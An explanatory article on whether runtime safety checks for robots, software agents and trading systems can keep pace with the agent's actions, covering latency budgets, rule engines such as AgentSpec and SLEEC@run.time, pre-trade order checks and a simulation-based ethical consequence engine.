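# Can Safety Checks Keep Pace with an Agent's Actions?

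## What does it mean for a safety check to keep pace with an agent?

A runtime safety check examines an action that an artificial agent proposes to take, or has just taken, and determines whether the agent should go ahead, stop, do something else, or ask a person. The agent may be a factory robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that edits files and sends emails through software tools. The check's rules may concern physical safety, company policy, or ethics. Roboticists call such checks shields or ethical governors, while builders of software agents mostly call them guardrails.

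Every check takes time to run. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a verdict that was right when the check began can be wrong by the time it ends. A program tidying a folder that nobody else uses can wait a minute for its verdict with no harm beyond the delay.

### Where a check sits in the loop

Agents of all these kinds run much the same loop, in which they observe their surroundings, choose an action, carry it out, and observe again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a safety check to this loop for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The check is a small program called a shield, computed in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions to pick from,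 or afterward, by checking the chosen action and replacing it only if it is unsafe.

Moral rules can be applied at the same two points. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes "pre-shields", which filter out impermissible actions before the agent chooses, and "post-shields", which check the action it has chosen. A post-shield that rejects an action must replace it, either with a safe default or with the highest-ranked action from a list supplied by the agent that passes the check.

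A shield's placement affects its timing. A pre-shield must check every available action, including many the agent would never have picked, but it can start as soon as the observation comes in. A post-shield that receives a single action checks only that one, but it cannot start until the agent has chosen, so its whole running time delays the action.

Software agents offer more places for a check, because a program can intercept an action at its start and at its end. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on governing business agents, puts a gate before each action, a monitor during it and an auditor after it, with a router that passes difficult cases to a person. For speed, the important difference is whether the agent waits for the check. A *blocking check* must finish before the action can go ahead. A *parallel check* runs while the agent keeps acting. An *after-the-fact check* examines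 an action already taken, so that someone can stop it, undo it or report it.

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a kit that developers use to build agents, describes a setting that makes checks on the user's request either blocking or parallel, with parallel as the default. It warns that in parallel mode the model may already have run tools by the time the check flags a problem. A parallel check therefore can't prevent what the agent does before then. That is tolerable if the agent changes a draft that the user can restore, but much less so if it sends an email, which nobody can unsend.

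### The timing terms

The *action interval* is the time between consecutive actions that affect the outside world. A motor controller may act every 10 milliseconds (ms). *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives an interval of roughly 100 ms to several seconds for software agents, most of it spent running the model and waiting for tools to respond.

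*Check latency* is the time from proposing an action to receiving the verdict on it. It includes queueing and network delays, which published measurements often leave out. The *time budget* is the longest a check can take before its verdict is no longer useful. The action interval or the speed at which the surroundings change sets this budget, whichever allows less time. The *deadline* is the moment the budget runs out.

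Deadlines can be hard or soft. Missing a *hard* deadline counts as failure. In *Real-Time scheduling*, Lipari and Palopoli (2015) give the example of an electronic brake, which must respond within a fixed delay after the driver presses the pedal. Missing a *soft* deadline only lowers the value of the result. Their example is a film player that has 25 ms to decode each frame and shows ugly blocks on the screen if it takes longer. They also argue that the distinction is less sharp than engineers used to think. When a new command comes late, a motor controller repeats the old one. The machine will often keep working after one miss, but too many in a row can make it uncontrollable.

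If an agent reaches its deadline without a verdict, it needs a *fallback action* that its designers chose in advance. For software, refusing to act is often good enough. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of cybersecurity agents to "fail closed" (block the action) if the reviewer does not answer in time. A car in the fast lane has no such neutral option, because doing nothing means continuing at speed.

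### Two conditions for keeping pace

A safety check keeps pace with an agent if each verdict arrives within its time budget and the checker completes checks at least as fast as the agent proposes actions. The second condition concerns *throughput*, the number of checks completed per second. A system can have enough throughput and still deliver every verdict too late. For example, ten copies of an 80 ms checker, started at staggered times, produce a verdict every 8 ms, but each verdict still arrives 80 ms after the action was proposed. Too little throughput eventually makes verdicts late as well. If a single 8 ms checker serves 200 agents that each act once a second, it receives 1.6 seconds of work every second. The first verdicts may arrive on time, but the queue keeps growing, so the wait eventually exceeds any budget.

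Real-time engineers have a compact test for overload. If each task *i* needs at most C<sub>i</sub> units of processor time and recurs every T<sub>i</sub> units, the load is

U = C<sub>1</sub>/T<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>/T<sub>2</sub> + …

If one processor always runs the most urgent task first, and the tasks are independent and must each finish before their next run is due, they will all meet their deadlines if and only if their total load, U, is at most 1. Lipari and Palopoli give an example of three tasks that need 1 unit of time in every 4, 2 in every 5 and 2 in every 6. U is 0.983, so all three meet their deadlines. But when the first three runs of the smallest task take 2 units instead of 1, all three tasks miss deadlines, including the two that did not overrun. If a robot runs its safety check on the same processor as its motor control, a slow check could delay the brakes in the same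 way. One remedy is to give each task a fixed reservation of processor time, so that a task that overruns delays only itself.

This is also why a good average proves little. Suppose that a check has a budget of 10 ms, that it usually takes 5 ms, and that every twentieth run takes 100 ms. The average is 9.75 ms, which is within the budget. But if a controller proposes an action every 10 ms and a single checker works through them in order, each slow run delays the ones behind it, and the queue needs most of the next nineteen turns to clear. One slow run in twenty therefore makes eighteen verdicts in twenty late. The check meets the throughput condition, which depends on the average time over a long period, but fails the latency condition, which depends on the *worst-case time*, the longest the computation can take on any allowed input.

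*Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases* (Stankovic, Son and Hansson, 1999) makes the same distinction between fast computing, which aims for a low average response time, and real-time computing, which has to meet the constraints of each transaction. Much of today's guardrail engineering is fast computing in this sense. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), for instance, sets a target of finishing 90% of calls in under 100 ms. The system meets it, with a median of 19 to 25 ms and 90% of calls finishing within 57 to 61 ms, excluding network time. The target sets no limit on the slowest 10% of calls. That hardly matters to someone waiting for a chatbot, but it means the figure can't be used as evidence that the system meets a hard deadline.

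On modern processors, as Lipari and Palopoli note, the worst-case running time may be orders of magnitude longer than the average and occur very rarely, so reserving time for it leaves the hardware idle most of the time. Machine safety engineers still tend to design for the worst case. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary of the current standard by the safety company Pilz, anyone who measures a machine's response time must use the highest of ten readings. Ten readings cannot establish a true worst case, and for elaborate ethical reasoning it is unclear whether anyone can state one.

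### One check, three agents

Take a check that never needs more than 80 ms and put it into three agents.

| Agent | Action interval | Share of the interval the check uses | Actions proposed per second | Checks one checker can complete per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor controller | 10 ms | 800% | 100 | 12.5 |
| Robot choosing its next move | 500 ms | 16% | 2 | 12.5 |
| Software agent | 10 s | 0.8% | 0.1 | 12.5 |

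The motor controller's check fails both conditions. If the controller waits for each check, it drops from 100 actions a second to at most 12.5, and it may not hold the machine steady at that rate if it was tuned for the higher one. Eight checkers working in rotation could keep up with 100 actions a second, but each verdict would still arrive eight steps after the command it checks.

The check fits within the robot's 500 ms, but the 16% figure slightly understates how tight the timing is, because everything else the robot must do has to fit in the same period. If seeing and planning already take 450 ms, the remaining 50 ms is too short for the check. The delay is barely noticeable for the software agent, but slower checks can delay it noticeably. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports an agent that took 3.75 seconds per step and a language-model check that added 1.57 seconds, or 42%.

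### Stale observations

A *stale observation* is information that was true when the agent looked but no longer holds when it acts. For anything that moves, a simple formula gives the size of the error:

distance = speed × delay

Safety standards assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. A pedestrian at that speed moves about 13 centimetres during an 80 ms check and 2.5 metres during a 1.57-second check, which is enough to step off the pavement into a lane.

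The delay in the formula runs from the observation to the completed response, so the check is only one part of it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…*, measured the whole delay for a robot arm that slows down when a camera system detects a worker nearby. They flashed a light and timed how long the arm took to reach its reduced speed. The delay was longest when the light flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, ranging from 305 ms to 812 ms across the four recognition methods they tested. At walking speed, a worker covers 488 to 1,299 millimetres in that time, and designers must add this to the distance at which the arm begins to slow.

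Extra floor space can therefore make up for a check's delay, and a slower check can even let the robot finish sooner if its results are better and the surroundings leave enough room. The slowest of the four methods, which picks out individual body parts, let the robot finish its screwing task in 22.8 seconds on average. With a method that only drew a box around the whole person, the robot took 24.8 seconds, even though the delay was less than half as long. The slower method located people far more accurately. The test involved one worker and one task, so the exact figures will not apply elsewhere.

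Data that doesn't describe motion can also go stale. Stankovic and colleagues give each reading a validity interval. A value recorded at time T and valid for a time t needs to be replaced by T + t, after which it is useless or even dangerous. They write that "a transaction that uses obsolete data more quickly is still incorrect," so a faster processor does not help if the reading is old.

If an agent's surroundings stay the same during a safety check, a slow verdict only causes delay, but if they change, the verdict may describe a situation that no longer exists. This can happen in software too, since prices, stock levels and shared documents change while an agent waits, although the software can often read the value again just before acting. The agent's own movement can also change the situation, even when the obstacle is stationary. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and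 Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed.

When the surroundings are moving, the deadline for a check also falls well before the harm. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield has to slow a car heading for a cliff long before the edge, while braking can still work. Similarly, a worker walking towards a factory robot arm from two metres away reaches it in 1.25 seconds. If the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, the system has 0.85 seconds to see the worker, choose an action and check it. From one metre away, it has about 0.2 seconds, so a check that was fast enough at two metres may now be too slow.

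### Reactive and deliberative control

Robots can choose actions in two broad ways. *Reactive control* chooses directly from the current input in a short, nearly fixed time, as when a bumper switch cuts the motor. *Deliberative reasoning* compares options, rules or predicted outcomes before acting. It can handle situations that have no preprogrammed response, but it takes longer as the number of options grows and as it looks further ahead. Reactive control can also be unsafe, since an emergency stop that is right in a warehouse can be dangerous on a motorway.

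*Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a layered design that addresses the risk that a plan may no longer be necessary or appropriate by the time the agent begins to carry it out. BDI (belief, desire and intention) is a standard scheme for agents that reason explicitly about their goals. The top layer selects goals, each with a priority and a deadline, and looks for a stored plan that achieves them. It calls a planner to work out a new plan only if it finds none. The middle layer checks whether the plan's preconditions still hold and whether the processor has time to run its tasks. It also monitors execution, and if conditions no longer match the plan's assumptions, it aborts the plan and reports to the top layer. The bottom layer runs short, repeating tasks on a real-time operating system.

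Each layer has its own interval, which limits how long a check can take there. The 80 ms check that was too slow for the motor loop can examine a plan covering the next few seconds, while a much simpler check runs on each command. The simpler check then has to catch anything that changes after the plan has passed.

Ethical checks are mostly deliberative, and their designers have had to deal with time pressure. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys the few systems that then reasoned explicitly about ethical concepts, including a governor that could veto the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons, a robot that simulated the consequences of its actions for people nearby, and a program that ranked emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. It reports that most of these systems made some compromise on real-time operation. The simulating robot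 shows what such a compromise can look like. Its first version evaluated every action in a simplified space, and a later version, for practical reasons, evaluated only a limited sample, which may have excluded a better action.

Their remark is a judgement based on a handful of prototypes, and they gave no figures to support it. They also said that the time pressure varies between systems. The simulating robot has to react quickly enough to prevent an accident. A system that mediates between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, watching for signs such as raised voices, has more time to reason. One that advises a committee would have minutes.

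## How long does it take to check an action against written rules?

Checking an action against written rules can take less than a microsecond or well over a second. Comparing a rule's conditions with facts the agent already has is usually the quick part. Gathering missing facts can take much longer, and so can whatever the agent must do once a rule applies.

### How a rule engine works

A rule engine is a program that stores rules and applies them as events occur. Each rule covers a kind of event, such as a payment the agent is about to make. When that event occurs, the engine checks whether each of the rule's conditions is true. If they all are, the engine stops the action, replaces it or asks someone. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

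In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) describe a language for writing such rules for agents that run on language models. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule's event is a transfer, its condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and its intervention is to ask the user for confirmation. Bob is the user's son, so the transfer goes through without confirmation. If Bob were a new colleague, the agent would have to ask.

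AgentSpec rules can respond to an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of a task. The engine can then stop the agent, run a different action, ask the user, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

### The cost of each event

Wang and colleagues timed their engine on two agents, one that writes and runs code and one that controls a robot arm. The engine took 1.42 ms on average to read a rule into memory, which it only has to do once. Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 ms for the code agent and 1.11 ms for the robot agent. The average run lasted 25.4 seconds for the code agent and 9.82 seconds for the robot agent, so one evaluation takes about 0.01% of a run.

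The engine evaluates conditions every time a relevant event occurs, so the cost should be compared with the gap between events rather than with a whole run. If the code agent takes ten actions in its 25.4 seconds, the gap is 2.54 seconds and the check uses 0.11% of it, which is still negligible. In a motor controller that acts every 10 ms, the same 2.83 ms would use 28% of the interval. Wang and colleagues also wrote rules for a self-driving car, including one that responds to any change in the car's surroundings, but they published no timings for it. Their figures are also averages, so they don't show the worst-case time.

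Once a rule applies, the delay depends on the intervention. Stopping the agent takes almost no time, while asking the user or a language model takes as long as they take to respond. Wang and colleagues did not report the model's response time, but the language-model check in *SAFETY SENTRY* added 1.57 seconds per step, about 550 times as long as evaluating the code agent's conditions. Even if only one action in a hundred needed such a check, that action would wait the full 1.57 seconds, and the average delay added across all actions would be 15.7 ms, more than five times as long as evaluating the conditions.

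False alarms add to the time that checking takes. In the code agent's tests, the rules flagged 333 programs for a person to inspect. The authors inspected them and let 58 (17%) run because those programs could do no harm. All the programs came from deliberately risky instructions, so the share could be quite different in ordinary work.

### Rules with exceptions

Ethical rules often need exceptions. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built SLEEC@run.time, a robot checker named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that its rules cover. Each rule has a default response, which "unless" clauses can replace in particular circumstances.

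Their main example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that guides patients with diabetes through their exercises and meals. One of its nine rules applies when a patient stops exercising during a session. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The exceptions depend on whether the patient did too few repetitions, whether the robot has already encouraged them, and whether the exercises have caused a physical problem.

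The engine checks the conditions in order. C<sub>0</sub> is the condition that starts the rule, and C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> and C<sub>3</sub> are the conditions of the exceptions. Response *i* applies when C<sub>0</sub> to C<sub>i</sub> are all true and C<sub>i+1</sub>, if there is one, is false. This gives four possible outcomes for the exercise rule.

| Situation when the patient stops | Robot's response |
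|---|---|
| Did all the repetitions | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Did too few, and the robot has not yet encouraged them | Encourages them |
| Did too few despite encouragement, with no physical problem | Asks on its screen how they want to continue |
| Did too few despite encouragement, with a physical problem | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

An exception takes effect only if every condition before it is also true. The engine stops at the first false condition, so if a patient completes all the repetitions but is in pain, it never reaches the condition about physical problems, and the patient sees the next exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not suspend a session for someone who only lacked motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program, outside the ethical rules.

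### Where the time goes

To measure the delay, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases by giving random values to the conditions in the nine rules. A small robot with a Raspberry Pi computer stood in for the humanoid. It sent the conditions over Wi-Fi to a workstation, which ran the checker and sent back the response. The checker chose the response that the rules required in all 750 cases. It took 76.1 ms on average, no more than 93 ms in 99% of cases, and 104 ms at most.

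The server that evaluates the rules took an average of 1.68 ms, only about 2% of the total. The rest of the component around it, called the Enforcer, took about 42 ms to keep track of the conditions and call the server. The authors think much of this came from passing requests between separate software containers. The remaining 32 ms or so was spent translating conditions and responses and sending messages, including an average of 3.4 ms for the Wi-Fi round trip. An engineer could probably remove much of the delay by combining these parts into one program, without changing the rules.

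The Enforcer's slowest run took 297 ms, longer than the 104 ms maximum for the whole system, because the system figure only covers cases where the checker sent the robot a new response. If no rule applies, the robot carries on, so SLEEC@run.time works as a parallel check. In a blocking version, the robot would wait for every verdict, including the one that took 297 ms. Most of the slow runs came just after the server had started, so running a few dummy cases before the robot begins work would probably help.

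### Adding more rules

De Sanctis and colleagues also tested 110 artificial rule sets with between 20 and 1,200 clauses, counting each default response and each exception as one clause. The care robot's own rules have 23 clauses. At 1,200 clauses, the Enforcer averaged 153 ms, but this excludes the time taken by the server that evaluates the rules, which causes most of the delay in large rule sets. The server's time roughly quadruples when the number of clauses doubles. It took up to about 300 ms for sets of around 300 clauses, so at the same rate of growth, 1,200 clauses would take about five seconds.

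Real rule sets have been much smaller so far. The largest that De Sanctis and colleagues used for comparison, Autocar, has 39 rules averaging 1.5 clauses each. The server took 15 ms on an artificial set of similar size. The researchers consider much larger sets unlikely in practice.

That may be true of a robot with one job, but they also expect robots to work in several settings, each with its own rules. Their rule language can restrict a rule to one setting, such as mealtimes. This makes a large rule set easier to write but no faster to run, because the engine treats the setting as one more condition and still goes through every rule. Loading a separate rule set for each setting would avoid this.

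The growth is less steep in the analysis by Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, which concerns agents that pause at regular intervals to check their own behaviour. The time for one round of checks is at most about

f × (m + a + e + v)

where f is the number of rules, m is the time to fetch a rule from memory, a is the time to decide whether it applies now, e is the time to evaluate it, and v is the time to decide whether events have violated it. Doubling the number of rules therefore only doubles the time, as long as the rules themselves don't become more complicated. The much steeper growth in SLEEC@run.time seems to come from its particular engine.

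Costantini nevertheless advises designers to keep the rules few and to match the frequency of the checks to how fast the environment changes. If a round of checks takes 20 ms and the agent runs one every second, checking uses 2% of its time, but a violation can go unnoticed for about a second. Running a round every 100 ms cuts that delay to about a tenth of a second but uses 20% of the agent's time. Costantini also mentions research that builds such rules into an agent's training instead, so much of the work is done before the agent acts.

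### Establishing the facts

The 76 ms in the care-robot tests doesn't include perception time, because a test program supplied each condition as true or false in place of the robot's sensors. In a real session, the robot would have to work out whether the patient was in pain, which could take far longer than evaluating the rule.

Some conditions are much easier to establish than others. One of the care robot's rules has an exception for when the room is too warm, which the engine can check by comparing a temperature reading with 26°C. Other exceptions depend on whether the patient is asleep, unwell or "particularly distressed". The robot could look for signs of pain in the heart rate from the patient's smartwatch, or it could ask and wait for an answer. In Bricher and Müller's factory tests, a robot arm took between 305 and 812 ms just to detect a nearby worker and slow down, and recognising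 pain is much harder than detecting a person. If establishing the facts takes 500 ms, making the rule server ten times as fast would save only 1.5 ms.

A robot can avoid this wait by updating its facts in the background before a check begins. But the check then uses the latest stored value, which may be out of date. For example, a patient who was comfortable at the last update may now be in pain.

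After the verdict, a robot may not be able to switch tasks immediately. De Sanctis and colleagues measured the time only until the robot received its new instruction, but they note that it must reach a stable state before it can safely change its behaviour.

Software agents have similar difficulties with facts. AgentSpec often avoids them by using lists people drew up in advance. One of its rules stops the robot arm from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant but can't pour water over a laptop. This rule covered 96 of the dangerous scenarios in the tests. With a full set of such rules, the robot agent completed none of the dangerous tasks, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

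Looking something up in a list is quick because someone has already decided what belongs on it, but the check is only as accurate as the list. If an object that can safely get wet is missing from the list of things that may get wet, the engine will block an action that it should allow. Facts about combinations of objects are even harder to list. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write the rules, one rule did not block putting a kettle full of wine on a stove, and another banned all pouring.

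The engine can check code by searching its text for signs of danger, such as an instruction to fetch and display a page from a website that is not on an approved list. Wang and colleagues accept that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. It would also be more work for the checker, and they did not measure how much longer it would take.

### Conflicts and gaps

Two rules can require incompatible actions. The care robot should close the door if a patient wants privacy, but it may need to leave the door open if the room is too warm. De Sanctis and colleagues resolved this conflict when they wrote the rules. The robot asks the patient for permission to leave the door open, and if the patient refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse. They also added a constraint that the robot must never receive instructions to open and close the door at the same time. Their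 method tests such constraints on random inputs before the robot goes into use.

Resolving conflicts in advance adds almost no delay while the robot is working, but it only helps with conflicts that someone has foreseen or that the tests have found. AgentSpec's engine carries out the interventions of every rule that applies, and Wang and colleagues define no order of priority among rules that conflict.

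A situation that no rule covers is harder to notice, because the engine treats it like a harmless one and lets the action go ahead without delay. De Sanctis and colleagues count the robot's behaviour as ethical whenever no rule is triggered. This assumes that the rules are complete, which they acknowledge may not be true. They interviewed four academic experts, partly to look for omissions, and one expert helped add a rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. The perfect score in the 750 tests is not evidence that the rules are complete, because the expected answers came from the rules.

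Wang and colleagues found gaps of this kind in rules written by o1, a language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a tenth of the risky coding scenarios as examples, and its rules caught 87.26% of the rest. Some of the scenarios the rules missed involved sensitive files that the examples had not mentioned.

### Checks on stock-market orders

Some of the fastest rule checks screen orders on their way to stock exchanges. US brokers must run them under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains why the checks must happen before an order reaches the exchange. Trading programs could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, a faulty program that repeatedly ordered 300 shares at $20 each could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody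 noticed for two minutes.

The broker's system must therefore block certain orders before they reach the exchange, such as those that would take a customer over a preset credit limit, have an implausible price or size, appear to be duplicates, or are for securities the customer may not trade. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), these checks must be automatic unless every step of the trade is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand.

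A-Team Insight's *Lime Brokerage Rolls LimeDirect Pre-Trade Risk; Minimises Latency, Shuns FPGA Technology* reports a broker's claim that its checks add less than 250 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in each direction. AgentSpec's evaluation for the code agent takes about 11,000 times as long. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* reports that a product checks the quantity, value and price of orders on the London Stock Exchange in under half a microsecond.

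Both figures come from the companies selling the checks. The London product runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, and its figure is plausible for that hardware. *FinHardBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can design financial hardware, describes risk checking as one stage in a trading system that usually runs on FPGAs, and says these chips offer predictable delays of less than a microsecond. The broker's figure is harder to assess because, according to A-Team Insight, the broker does not use FPGAs for its checks and declined to give details of the technology it does use.

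A check can run this fast if it only has to compare a few numbers. For an order to buy q shares at price p, the main tests are simple:

- **Quantity:** q ≤ Q
- **Value:** q × p ≤ V
- **Price:** |p − r| ≤ d
- **Credit:** E + q × p ≤ L

Here Q and V are the largest quantity and value allowed, r is the current market price, d is the largest difference allowed from r, E is the customer's existing exposure, and L is the credit limit. Every number is either in the order or already in memory. Every order takes the same amount of work to check, so on dedicated hardware the worst-case time can be close to the average.

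Each test catches different mistakes. In one of the SEC's examples, someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 accidentally enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. The value test can't catch this, because both orders come to $4,000, but the price test can.

People do the slower reasoning in advance. The SEC expects brokers to research each customer's business, finances and trading patterns before setting credit limits, and it estimated that setting the limits would take a broker about ten hours. A fast check is of little use if this work is poor. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms that failed to set reasonable limits.

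Brokers can also simplify a check by making it stricter. Suppose a customer has a total credit limit of $1 million and trades on five exchanges. To apply the limit exactly, the broker's system has to track the customer's orders on all five. The SEC allows the broker to set a separate limit of $200,000 on each exchange instead, as long as it doesn't raise one limit when the customer leaves another unused. The check for each exchange then needs only the orders on that exchange, but it will block a $250,000 order from a customer who has ordered nothing else, even though the total limit would allow it.

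Fraud and market manipulation are much harder to reduce to comparisons like these, since they can depend on a trader's intentions and on patterns across many orders. The SEC lets brokers look for such violations after the trade and does not require them to do so immediately. A language model might be able to judge some of these cases but would be too slow to screen each order. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites a trading simulation in which a language model took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision. A program that places 1,000 orders a second would place 710 to 1,300 orders in that time.

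Even very fast checks can be too slow for some traders. The record time for turning market data into an order is 13.9 nanoseconds, according to *Exstill*, so a 250-nanosecond check would take about 18 times as long. The Chicago Fed (2012) warned that some brokers might loosen their checks to send orders faster. Carol Clark, a policy specialist there, reported in The Trade's *Fed fears increase in runaway algos* that most of the interviewed trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to reduce latency.

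## What changes when the check must predict consequences?

A stock-market check compares numbers it already has, but a robot that sees someone walking towards a hole in the pavement has to estimate what will happen over the next few seconds. Stepping into the person's path might save them or cause a collision, so the robot has to predict where both of them will end up, and do the same for each other action it could take. The time this takes depends on how many actions it considers, how far ahead it looks and how closely it models the people nearby.

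### How a consequence engine works

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot that makes such predictions with a simulator inside its control system. They call the mechanism a consequence engine. This is the simulating robot in Dennis and Fisher's survey. The engine goes through the same steps over and over:

1. It loads the current positions and headings of the robot and anyone nearby into the simulator.
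2. It simulates one of the robot's possible next actions, along with what the other people would do in the meantime.
3. It scores the danger to the robot and to each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other action.
5. It applies an ethical rule to the scores and passes the result to the robot's controller, which adjusts its choice.

The researchers illustrate the scoring with a robot that has four possible actions as a person walks towards a hole.

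| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls into the hole |

The rule picks the action that leaves the human in the least danger. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule picks an action that is safe for the robot. Here the human's scores differ between actions, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and accepts a collision, even though two other actions would carry no risk to itself.

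The engine is a parallel check that runs alongside the robot's main controller. The controller carries out the current action in steps, ten per second, and infrared sensors keep the robot from bumping into things. About twice a second, the engine completes a round and may change the robot's course. It sends no result to the controller until it has tested every action, so if a round ran late, the robot would continue its current action.

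### The simulation budget

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second e-puck without an engine stood in for the person. The number of actions that the engine could test in each round follows from three figures:

actions = time per round × simulator speed ÷ look-ahead

A round lasted 0.5 seconds and the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each round could cover 300 seconds of simulated events. With a look-ahead of 10 seconds, that was enough to simulate 30 actions, at about 17 ms each. The researchers left scoring out of this calculation because it took much less time than the simulation.

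Only the first row of the table below describes the real robot. The others apply the same formula to more demanding designs.

| Design | Simulated time available per round | Simulated time needed per action | Actions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 300 s | 10 s | 30 |
| Look-ahead doubled | 300 s | 20 s | 15 |
| More detailed model of the person, which halves the simulator's speed | 150 s | 10 s | 15 |
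| Both of these changes | 150 s | 20 s | 7 |
| Two people, each of whom might do any of three things | 300 s | 90 s | 3 |

In the last row, the two people's choices combine in nine ways, and the engine has to simulate each robot action against all nine. A robot that tests only three actions may never consider the one that would have worked. It could instead test all 30 and take longer, but doubling the look-ahead would then lengthen each round to one second, and the verdict would be based on older observations.

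Time was already tight in the real experiment. Each action was a point on the floor that the robot could drive to, and the researchers tested only a 6 by 5 grid of points covering one square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. Covering the whole arena at the same spacing would have required about 119 points and a round of two seconds, which was too long.

These predictions also assume that the robot sticks to one action for the whole 10 seconds. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, explain that letting the robot change actions along the way creates a tree of possibilities too large to search in full. If the robot could switch just once, halfway through, 30 actions would become 900 sequences. Simulating them would take almost 8 seconds, even if the engine ran each shared first half only once.

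More computers can produce the verdict sooner, because each action's prediction is independent of the others. Blum and colleagues' simulator accepts requests over a network, so a designer can divide the work among several machines. In principle, 30 machines could test 30 actions, one each, in about 17 ms plus the network delay.

### What the half second leaves out

The simulator needed more computing power than the e-puck's board could supply, so it ran on a laptop connected to the robot over Wi-Fi. Cameras around the arena tracked reflective markers on both robots, so the e-puck did not have to locate the proxy human with its own sensors. The researchers had also programmed the layout of the arena in advance. The half second therefore includes almost no time for perception. Judging by Bricher and Müller's factory tests, a robot that relied on its own cameras could use up much or all of the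 half second before it predicted anything.

The robots also moved slowly. The proxy human covered 0.7 metres during the engine's 10-second lookahead, or about 3.5 cm per half-second round. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 cm in one round, which is farther than the proxy human moved in the full 10 seconds.

The model of the person was also very simple, since the engine assumed that the proxy human would continue in a straight line at its current speed. A real pedestrian might notice the hole and stop. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes a later robot that could call out "danger!" to a proxy human. If the proxy human replied that it had understood, the robot stopped treating it as unaware of the danger and did not intervene. A warning like this can replace a lot of simulation, but only if there is time to wait for the reply.

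### A dilemma that speed did not solve

Winfield and colleagues ran three trials. In the first, the robot was alone and its direct route to the goal led into the hole. It steered around the hole every time. In the second, the proxy human headed for the hole. The robot left its route and came close enough to trigger the proxy human's collision avoidance, which turned the proxy away from the hole. This worked in every run, and the robot then continued to its goal.

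The third trial added a second proxy human. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. The robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs: both in 3 runs (9%) and only one in 16. It saved neither in the other 14.

In one of the failures, the robot saved neither proxy human even though its engine kept to its time budget. The robot had detected the danger to both by the 5.7-second mark, and by the 10.5-second mark it was too late to save either. The engine had time for about nine complete rounds in between.

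The 2014 paper attributes the failure to scores that favoured neither proxy human, so the robot tried to save both at once. The text of a talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025), adds that the robot could change its decision every half second and had no memory of its previous choice. When two rescues score almost the same, a small change in position can reverse their order, and the robot turns around and loses the ground it has gained. Winfield calls this dithering. In one filmed run, the robot could easily have reached one of the proxy humans, but it dithered and both fell into the hole.

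The successful rescues owed a lot to chance. The robots' starting positions and times varied slightly, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one proxy human before the other, and the robot set off to save that one. The researchers note that the engine ran only twice a second, which gave the robot time to commit to one rescue. A faster engine would have shortened the period in which only one proxy human seemed to be in danger, so the robot might have saved fewer of them.

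Starting afresh also has an advantage. The proxy human did not travel in a perfectly straight line, and each new round corrected the errors in the last prediction, which helped the robot intercept it reliably in the second trial. If the robot had stuck to its first prediction, it would have dithered less but might have missed more often. How often an agent should reconsider is therefore a separate design decision from how fast it can.

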